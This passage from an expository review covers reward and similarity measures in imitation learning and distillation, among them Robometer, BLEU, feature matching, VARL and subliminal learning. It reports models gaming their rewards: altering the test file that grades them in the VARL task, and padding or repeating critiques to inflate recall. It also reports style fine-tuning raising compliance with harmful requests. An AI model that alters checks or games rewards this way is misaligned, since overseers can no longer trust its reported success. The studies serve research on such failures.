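Robometer scored the starting policy's successes 0.64 on average, its wrong-object failures 0.61, and its remaining failures about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Robometer can therefore rank successes above wrong-object failures and still make both more common, because wrong-object failures increase if they outscore the attempts they replace.

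Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the results of a second task before training. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

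Developers can use the same comparison as a check before training. They collect 120 to 512 attempts from the starting policy, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run, then label the outcomes and compare the average scores. The check's predictions were correct in all nine main studies, although the researchers made two of them after training.

Robometer compares a video with an instruction, and part of its error comes from how it handles the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. A demonstration would at least show which drawer to open, but the reweighting formula applies to any reward, including one based on distance from a demonstration. If an encoder places the opening of either drawer near the demonstration and a motionless robot far away, training can make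 both kinds of opening more common. Huey and colleagues' agents copied the arm's motion but missed the object, which suggests that some encoders have this weakness. Developers could run the same check on their rewards.

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the video frames again and scored them with Robometer. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward improved success about as much as training on true completion, without a clear increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving any objects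 didn't help, so the improvement came from returning the objects to their starting positions.

The method needs a simulator during training, though the resulting policies also worked on the real robot. It also removes evidence of any other damage, so if the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase, the new frames show the vase standing. This didn't add to the problem in the drawer task, where the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful attempts, rose by about 5 percentage points whether training used the repaired reward or true completion. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, which would have penalized damage. That failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

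## Language-model experiments that change the measure of resemblance

Suppose a chatbot's training data contains one answer to a traveler's question, "The last train leaves at 8". "The final train departs at 8" and "You can catch the last train until 8" would serve the traveler equally well. "The last train leaves at 9" differs from the recorded answer by only one digit, but a traveler who believes it could miss the train.

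Log loss depends only on the probability that the model assigns to the recorded text. A model that uses the three correct sentences equally often assigns the recorded one a probability of one third, so its loss is 1.10. A model that gives the recorded answer in 60% of cases and the wrong time in the other 40% has a loss of only 0.51. The second model scores better because probability assigned to a paraphrase raises the loss as much as probability assigned to a mistake.

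Varied demonstrations would fix the problem. If the three correct sentences were equally common in the data, the model that uses all of them would have the lowest possible loss, and the other model's loss would be infinite. But fine-tuning data often contains just one answer per question, so researchers have tried changing the score instead of the data.

Changing the score usually changes the training procedure too. Log loss needs only the recorded text, whereas most alternatives score text the model writes itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the measure scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring answers more probable. An improvement over ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from the new measure or from practice on the model's own answers. Comparisons between two rewards give clearer evidence about the measure, because both include that practice.

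### Counting shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, finds what share of an answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also appear in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalizes answers that are too short. For the wrong train time, the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76.$$

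"The final train departs at 8" shares no three consecutive words with the reference, so it scores zero unless the program smooths the counts. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. On this metric, the sentence with the wrong time scores 0.83 and the paraphrase scores 0.67.

BLEU scores nevertheless match people's preferences surprisingly often. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 prompts from a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had other language models write reference answers, and predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, the prediction was right 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two reward models (networks trained on human preferences) and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

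The train example is harder than most of these comparisons because users rarely choose between two answers that differ by one digit. The better answer usually also has the right format and more of the right facts, so it shares more words with a good reference. But the references have to be good, since agreement fell to 60.9% when a very small model wrote them. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because people can write the same expression in many ways.

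Chang and colleagues then trained models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, using the same reference answers either for ordinary fine-tuning or to compute a BLEU reward. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 34.3 on four benchmarks before training, 40.0 after fine-tuning and 44.6 after training with BLEU. Training with a reward model raised the average to 45.9, while random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so training without an informative reward explains little of the gain. On a Llama model, fine-tuning did slightly better than BLEU, averaging 33.2 against 32.2.

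A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, which shares an author with *BLEUBERI*. They trained two Qwen models to write long answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least 4 out of 5.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 53% |
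| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15% | 14% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 9% | 41% |
| BERTScore reward | 7% | 48% |
| PrefBERT reward | 65% | 71% |

BERTScore compares the vectors that a network assigns to words in context, so it can match some synonyms, but it did no better than ROUGE-L on the smaller model. Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small network that takes the reference and the model's answer together and predicts the rating a person would give. It learned which differences from a reference lower people's ratings by training on 19,000 rated examples.

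Differences in the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no training in following instructions, while Li and colleagues began with the developer's finished chat models. Li and colleagues' reference answers came from a Reddit forum, web documents and an older OpenAI model, and may often have been worse than what the chat models already wrote. If so, moving closer to them would lower quality, and ordinary fine-tuning on them did lower it. In *BLEUBERI*, too, the finished chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.2, well above the BLEU-trained version.

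### Comparing meanings

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a vector, so two paraphrases can score as nearly identical even if they share few words. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained models to explain their answers and compared a reward based on such vectors with one based on ROUGE, which measures word overlap. With other language models as judges, the models trained on the encoder reward led by 47 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The two versions gave correct answers almost equally often, so the difference was in the explanations.

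Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a similar reward to improve a model's Tibetan. If $s$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the model's text and the reference, the reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s > \tau.\end{cases}$$

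They set the threshold $\tau$ at the level the model had reached after a short round of fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a similarity of 0.8 would receive half the maximum reward, and anything at or below 0.6 would receive none. The threshold keeps the model from being rewarded for vague topical resemblance.

The encoder handled both Tibetan and Chinese, so a text that mixed the two languages could still score as similar to the reference. The model produced such mixtures, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for staying in one language, based on a simple check of the script. They gave similarity a weight of 1.5 and the language reward a weight of 1.

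With the language check in place, training with the cosine reward led to an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for a BLEU reward. This test favors the cosine reward, which optimizes similarity. In translation, ordinary fine-tuning on all the data did better than the cosine reward, reaching a similarity of 0.83, and a language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned model 59% to 34%. For writing headlines, where many answers are acceptable, the judge preferred the cosine-trained model 51% to 35%.

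The cosine-trained translation model also kept more of its ability in Chinese, scoring 47.0 on a reading test, compared with 41.8 for the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the cosine measure, which doesn't force the model to copy exact wording. But fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high and made three passes through the data instead of one, so it may simply have changed the model more.

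### Counting shared points

A measure can also compare texts point by point. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide which of two answers is better and explain why. Even strong models often reached the right verdict through a flawed critique, so the researchers added a reward for critiques that resemble a human's. Another language model listed the points in both critiques and matched them. Recall is the share of the human's points that the trained model also made, precision is the share of the trained model's points that the human also made, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

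On 49 hand-labeled critiques, recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad ones. With the strongest scoring model, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 86% for F1 and 80% for precision. Using recall as a reward, however, led the model to produce too many critiques, and its performance on benchmarks fell. If the human makes two points and the model makes twenty that include both, recall is perfect, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. The labeled critiques did not reveal this problem because no model had yet been rewarded for writing so many points.

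Wang and colleagues switched to an F1 score that counted only the main points. In longer training runs, the model began repeating the same critique many times, presumably because each copy of a correct point counted as another match. They then told the scoring model to check for repetition. On all seven test sets, the final version chose the better answer more often than a version without the critique reward, by about two percentage points on average.

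For structured outputs, designers can write separate rules for different kinds of content. In *STAR*, Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to call software functions with named arguments. Their reward compares text arguments by ROUGE-L, gives credit for numbers only if they match exactly, and averages the results. On a benchmark with an unfamiliar output format, the model scored 53.0 with this reward and 35.7 with an all-or-nothing reward.

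Exact matching gives no credit to an argument with a wrong digit, but the average still weights every argument equally. Suppose a bank transfer has four arguments: the recipient, the amount, the currency and a note. A call with the wrong amount scores 0.75, while a call with a partly reworded note might score 0.88. To make the amount count for more, a designer would have to add a weight, which the published formula doesn't include.

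### Matching average features

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take their features from inside a language model. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, makes a frozen copy of the model before training. The copy reads a prompt $c$ followed by an answer $y$, and its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a feature vector $\phi(c,y)$. The method then tries to minimize the squared distance between the average features of the model's answers and those of the demonstrator's:

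$$L = \mathbb{E}_c\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \text{model}}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demo}}[\phi(c,y)] \big\rVert^2.$$

The data usually has only one demonstrated answer per prompt, so nobody can compute the second average directly. But using the single answer in its place changes the loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so the best model stays the same. For $n$ sampled answers, the basic reward for answer $j$ is

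$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i).$$

The alignment term, on the left, rewards similarity to the demonstration. The diversity term subtracts similarity to the model's other answers. Suppose half the demonstrated answers to a travel question recommend the bus and half the train, and their feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If three of the model's four answers recommend the bus, each of those three receives an average reward of −1/3, while the answer recommending the train receives 1. The reward therefore moves the model toward an even split. Without the diversity term, both recommendations would receive 1, and the reward would not correct the imbalance.

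The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from worked programming problems. The model trained with unit tests earned a reward whenever its program passed them all. The log loss figures come from problems held out from training.

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved in 16 tries | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
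| Unit-test reward | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Feature matching did about as well as the unit tests without running any programs. In one example problem, the model had to count how often a phrase occurs in a text, including overlaps. The fine-tuned model wrote a sensible-looking loop that missed the overlaps because it jumped ahead by the length of the phrase after each match. The feature-matching model correctly moved ahead by one character.

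Feature matching also beat ordinary fine-tuning on log loss, the measure that fine-tuning optimizes. Most runs included a small log-loss term, but the result held without it. As with the reweighted driving policy, training with the new measure produced a better model even when judged by the old measure, so different priorities can't fully explain the improvement. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their method approximates a chi-squared divergence, which is close to KL when the model is near the demonstrator.

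Translation had no unit tests, so the comparison model trained on a BLEU reward. After a first round of fine-tuning, this model had the highest BLEU score for single translations, 0.195 against 0.185 for feature matching. Feature matching scored higher on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, with 0.734 against 0.724.

### Are the features rich enough?

Feature matching guarantees a copy of the demonstrator only if no two different distributions of answers have the same average features. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesize that their features come close to meeting this condition, but the features can't meet it exactly. They trained on continuations of eight tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ of these. A few thousand averages can't determine a distribution over so many possibilities, just as the average gap to the car ahead doesn't determine whether a driver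 sometimes tailgates.

The assumption is much more plausible if the demonstrator always gives the same answer. The feature vectors all have the same length, so their average can have that length only if they are identical. The model can therefore match such a demonstrator only by giving that answer every time, or answers that the frozen network maps to the same vector.

The reward used in the experiments is also cruder than the basic formula. To keep a few directions from dominating the comparison, the method rescales the features according to how much they vary, which it estimates from only four of the model's answers. Jelassi and colleagues show in an appendix that, after rescaling, any two answers with different features are almost certain to be at right angles. The diversity term therefore treats even paraphrases as completely different and penalizes only repeats. It is 0 for an answer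 that occurs once among the four, 1.33 for one that occurs twice and 2 if all four are the same.

The alignment term still reflects similarity to the demonstration, but it ignores any part of the demonstration's vector that no combination of the four answers can reproduce. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly minimize any particular loss with these changes.

Tests of the frozen network also cast doubt on how much rich features matter. Replacing its trained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and a network with 7 billion parameters did no better than the one with 1.5 billion. Removing the rescaling reduced performance more. The method clearly works on these tasks, but some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from training the model on its own continuations.

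### A discriminator with a gate

VARL, the adversarial method in *Right in the Right Way*, gives an answer the reward $D(\phi(y))$ if it passes an automatic check and zero otherwise. If the reward were the log-ratio instead, a correct answer that looked artificial, with $D = 0.1$, would earn −2.2, less than a wrong answer.

The feature map $\phi$ removes details that the discriminator might otherwise exploit, such as length and formatting. For stories, another language model computes $\phi$ by summarizing features such as plot, style and tone. When the discriminator read whole stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories fluctuated widely in length during training and were of lower quality. The designers express their priorities in the prompt that requests the summary. If a character's name changes halfway through a story, the summary will probably omit the change,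 in which case the discriminator can't penalize it.

VARL was first tested on fixing bugs in short programs, with human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the check. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of the edits closely matched those of human edits. A model trained only on the unit tests was also accurate, but it tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite an instruction not to.

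A model trained with the discriminator alone also made small edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Comparing the two programs easily shows the size of an edit, but checking whether the edit works requires following what the program does. Like a wrong train time, a wrong fix can differ from the correct one by a single character and still look human-written. Once the model's edits were as small as the humans', the discriminator apparently couldn't detect any other difference well enough to teach correctness.

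For stories, the check was whether a language-model judge preferred the story to a human one written for the same prompt. When a different, stronger judge evaluated the results, the share of stories that beat the human version rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the check alone produced a slightly higher share, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones because its discriminator penalizes such overuse.

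In the last test, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file of tests that would grade it, so it could pass by altering the tests. About 10% of the demonstrations cheated in this way. VARL raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated in about 1% of attempts. An ideal discriminator would push the model to cheat as often as the demonstrations do, so this low rate depends partly on the particular discriminator and might not occur with another.

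The usual safeguard, a KL penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model, kept cheating no lower than 96% at any strength tested. If the fine-tuned model cheats in one attempt out of a hundred, always cheating has a divergence of at least 4.6 nats. The strongest penalty multiplied the divergence by 0.01, so the penalty could be as little as 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. VARL's discriminator evaluates the whole output, and once cheating became common, it could use cheating to identify outputs as the model's.

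The researchers also tried adding the discriminator's score to the result of the check instead of multiplying the two. A cheating answer then still earned a point for passing, and the results on this task were worse. On bug fixing, the two formulas worked about equally well.

### What each measure leaves out

The table compares the measures by what they don't penalize.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
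|---|---|---|
| Log loss | The model's probability for the recorded text | Whether its other answers are paraphrases or mistakes |
| BLEU and ROUGE-L | Shared words and sequences of words | Shared meaning in other words; which words matter most |
| Cosine similarity | Vectors for whole texts | Whatever the encoder drops, such as a change of language |
| Recall of critiques | Which of the human's points the model makes | Any number of extra points |
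| F1 of critiques | Matching points, relative to both lists | Wording and order; repetition, until the researchers added a check |
| Function-call similarity | Arguments, one at a time | Which argument matters most |
| Feature matching | Average activations of a frozen network | Differences that leave the averages unchanged |
| VARL's discriminator | Human and model outputs that pass the check | Whatever the feature map removes |

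Function-call similarity is the only one of these measures with an explicit rule that any wrong digit counts as an error. VARL can also penalize a wrong digit severely, but it does so through unit tests, which measure whether the program works, not how closely it resembles a human's.

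## What language models trained on other models' outputs have copied

Developers often use distillation, which means training one language model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. The usual method is still ordinary fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss, although other losses can be used. Researchers can then check which of the teacher's characteristics the student acquired.

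### Answers that look like ChatGPT's

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

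On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and more training data sometimes lowered their scores. Their style still kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Feature | Before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
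|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one model trained on ChatGPT's outputs gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave ratings that followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

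The imitating models probably learned style first because learning to open with an overview reduces log loss on thousands of answers, while learning who sang a particular song reduces it on only a few.

But the same loss can also improve factual answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after training on the broad collection of conversations. Training it instead on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test raised the score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Part of the drop to 15 may be an effect of style, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty sentence containing the right name can count as wrong.

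Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students mainly lacked knowledge, because starting from a larger model helped far more than adding conversations. They varied the data and the size of the student but not the loss, so their results don't show whether students trained with another loss would have learned more facts from the same conversations.

### Longer reasoning, but not on the same problems

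Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. People take longer over harder problems, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason tend to write more on the same problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern survives distillation. The study compared 14 models on six kinds of problem with human response times, including arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about causes. The models included the teacher DeepSeek-R1, six students trained on its reasoning and, as baselines, six ordinary chat models from the same families as the students.

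| | Teacher | Students | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reasoning length and human response time | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Average accuracy | 97.2% | 90.0% | 85.7% |

The students' reasoning had roughly the same overall distribution of lengths as the teacher's, but the students often wrote at length on different problems. They used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their baselines. Hu and colleagues conclude that students produce outputs longer than their baselines' by a fixed factor, however hard the problem is.

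A fixed factor can't explain the weaker correlation. The correlation uses the logarithms of the lengths, so multiplying every length by 2.44 adds 0.89 to every logarithm and leaves the correlation at 0.53. The students must also have changed which problems got the longer answers. The figure of 2.44 comes from each model's average token use and accuracy, so it doesn't show how the extra tokens were spread over easy and hard problems.

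The longer reasoning may still have been useful. All six students had a higher average accuracy than their baselines. Accuracy rose most on syllogisms, from 84% to 96%, and on problems about relations between things, from 79% to 87%. Arithmetic scores were already close to 100%. On everyday causal judgments, three students did better than their baselines and three did worse.

A user who mainly wants correct answers would therefore choose the students, while one who pays by the token might prefer the baselines. Few users care whether a model's effort correlates with human response times. The weaker correlation is evidence that the students failed to copy how the teacher distributes its effort, but they may still have become better at reasoning.

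Hu and colleagues blame the loss, which gives a crucial logical step the same weight as filler. But they note that the baselines had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the loss alone can't be responsible. The teacher is also a different model from the students and learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The researchers used chat versions as controls instead of the raw pretrained models, so the baselines don't show how the models behaved before any fine-tuning.

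Researchers can't separate these causes by inspecting student models after training. To isolate the effect of the loss, they would have to train the same student twice on the same reasoning, changing only how the loss weights the tokens.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Researchers can learn more about what student models copy by damaging the demonstrations. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 examples of another model's reasoning, then repeated the training with altered versions of the examples. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

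| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Original reasoning | 66.3% |
| Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

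The sudden collapse between 70% and 100% random digits makes sense under log loss. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that can work out the correct digit should still give it the highest probability. If all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so doing the calculation doesn't reduce the student's loss.

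Shuffling the steps keeps all of them but makes each one hard to predict from the one before. The student models learned to write steps that don't follow from each other. Over 92% of their responses began with an expression such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

The form of written reasoning includes both phrases that could be removed and the order in which each step builds on earlier ones. A student model can copy the phrases without reasoning, but it can only write a step that follows from the last one by using the last one. A student that copies the form faithfully, including the order, therefore has to carry out the reasoning too.

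The students in this experiment also adjusted their effort to difficulty. Training on the original reasoning made responses about 6 times as long on the easiest benchmark and 19 times as long on the hardest. Training therefore didn't lengthen all responses by the same factor, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the weaker correlation that Hu and colleagues found. Li and colleagues compared averages for whole benchmarks of mostly difficult mathematics, whereas Hu and colleagues compared individual problems, many of them easy.

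Incorrect steps do more damage in other conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. They planted realistic errors in the solutions and usually carried each error through to the end. As the share of damaged solutions rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 44% to 14%. Unlike random digits, consistent errors don't leave the correct digit as the best guess. The larger model in the other experiment could also solve more than half of its test problems before training.

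Misra and colleagues then trained the same models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% however badly the solutions had been damaged. After this training, a model first fine-tuned on only eight three-line examples with nonsensical sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69%, compared with 61% for one fine-tuned on correct, full solutions and 35% for one with no fine-tuning. The model apparently learned where to put its reasoning and its answer from the examples, and learned to calculate from the reward. The experiment covers only one small model and one set of problems, so larger models may gain more from correct demonstrations.

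Models can also copy examples in a prompt without being trained on them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten of its own earlier programs for a task. The share of new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16% to 34%, and the worst program gained more copies than the best. Labeling each program with its score changed this only slightly. Shuffled or corrupted examples helped about as much as intact ones, unlike in fine-tuning.

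### How much fine-tuning has to add

These experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023. It holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples can turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

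Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using undefined terms. They replace "knowledge" and "format" with the length of a computer program. If $T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model, the complexity of the task given the model is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

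the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. Any prompt, training examples or extra weights that the program needs count toward its length. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

On school mathematics problems, a program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from below 30% to 72%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78%. A smaller model needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. Supporters and critics can therefore both be right, because a very short program may produce most of the possible improvement while the rest takes far more information.

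The measured lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't measure how long a program would have to be without the pretrained model, so they have to assume the tasks are complex to begin with.

The hypothesis fits the finding that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs learned a new layout easily but few new facts. Gudibande and colleagues likewise see fine-tuning mainly as a way to draw out knowledge a model already has. They warn that training a model on answers that require information it lacks may teach it to guess.

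In the 2026 version, "superficial" means that fine-tuning adds little information, but even a small amount can have large consequences. One bit is enough to choose between two behaviors the model can already produce, such as refusing a dangerous request and complying with it.

### Poems and refusals

Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied some of its caution. As Gudibande and colleagues added training data, these models produced less toxic text and declined some requests much as ChatGPT did. The training conversations included refusals, so copying those refusals reduced the log loss.

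Training on harmless answers alone can have the opposite effect. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on GPT-4o's answers to harmless requests that all asked for the same style, such as a list or a poem. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests in that style. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

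| Added to the training data | Lists | Poems | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +28.0 | +39.4 | +56.7 |
| Safety examples in varied styles | -3.2 | +16.6 | +9.6 |
| 50 safety examples in the same style | -3.6 | -1.5 | -8.6 |

A model trained only on harmless poem requests never sees one it should refuse. The loss is the same for a model that writes any poem and one that first considers whether the request is harmful, because both give the same answers to the training prompts. Adding 50 safety examples in the same style to 10,000 other examples was enough for training to favor the second model. Safety examples in varied styles worked about as well for lists, but much less well for poems and legal documents.

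In another, smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests increased most sharply when the requests had the same style as the training data. Replacing half of the training requests with versions that didn't ask for a style largely prevented the increase.

### Optional tool calls

Students can also copy a teacher's working habits. To cancel a flight, for example, an agent has to call the cancellation tool, but looking up the reservation first is optional. Log loss doesn't distinguish between the two calls, so a student trained on the teacher's recordings learns both, whether or not the lookup is useful.

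*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of such habits. For each task, it treats a tool as mandatory if every model that succeeded used it, and as optional if only some did. It then calculates how often each model agreed with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about using or skipping the optional tools. Leaving out the mandatory tools keeps two models from looking alike just because a task can be done in only one way.

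Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed 82.6% of the time in thinking mode but only 70.2% without it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's own models, agreed 81.0% of the time. The other companies' models ranged from 68.1% to 80.4%.

High agreement doesn't prove that a company trained its model on Claude's outputs. The models may have learned from similar public data, or independently arrived at the same sensible routine. The measure also depends on which models are included, because a tool counts as mandatory only if every successful model uses it.

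Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence that habits pass from teacher to student in a controlled test, where they trained a student on a known teacher. They measured similarity with a broader score that combines optional tool choices, the order of calls, and the reuse of results. By this score, the student became more similar to its teacher and less similar to an unrelated model. Older similarity measures rose for both, so they couldn't be used to distinguish copying the teacher from general improvement. If many students copy the same teacher, they may share its mistakes, which makes them less useful for checking each other's work.

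### Preferences passed on through numbers

A student model can pick up some traits from a teacher's outputs even when a reader would find no sign of those traits in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favorite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

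*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to express a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

Log loss can register differences too small for a reader to notice. Suppose the teacher's preference makes one digit appear 11% of the time instead of 10%. A student that doesn't match this shift incurs only 0.0005 nats of extra loss per digit. But over 10,000 training examples with 30 digits each, the extra loss adds up to about 160 nats, so training pushes the student to match the teacher's digits. The resulting weight changes may also affect its answers about animals.

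*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA, a common way to save computation, leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. The researchers used a teacher that loved wolves and measured how often the student mentioned wolves when asked about its preferences. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

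| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The preference disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student without the standard opening instructions it had seen in training, with the rate falling from 50.4% to 12.9% at rank 32. A simple correction may be unable to match the teacher's digits without also changing the model's preferences, while a more complex one can change the digits alone.

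Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. Much of the research on open models has used LoRA; *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, used it with a rank of 8. But Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models, so it isn't clear that LoRA explains those results.

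In one experiment on subliminal learning, recounted by Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) changed the fine-tuning loss to exclude tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed. The student still received the same numbers as input, but it no longer acquired the teacher's preference.

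## Studies that ask people what counts as similar

The student models that picked up a preference for wolves from lists of numbers were matching differences too small for a reader to notice. A designer who wants an agent to match only the differences people care about could ask people what those are. Few people can list every feature they use to judge a robot's behavior, and people are better at comparing behaviors than at scoring similarity on a scale. Researchers therefore often show them three examples and ask which two are most alike.

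### Choosing two out of three

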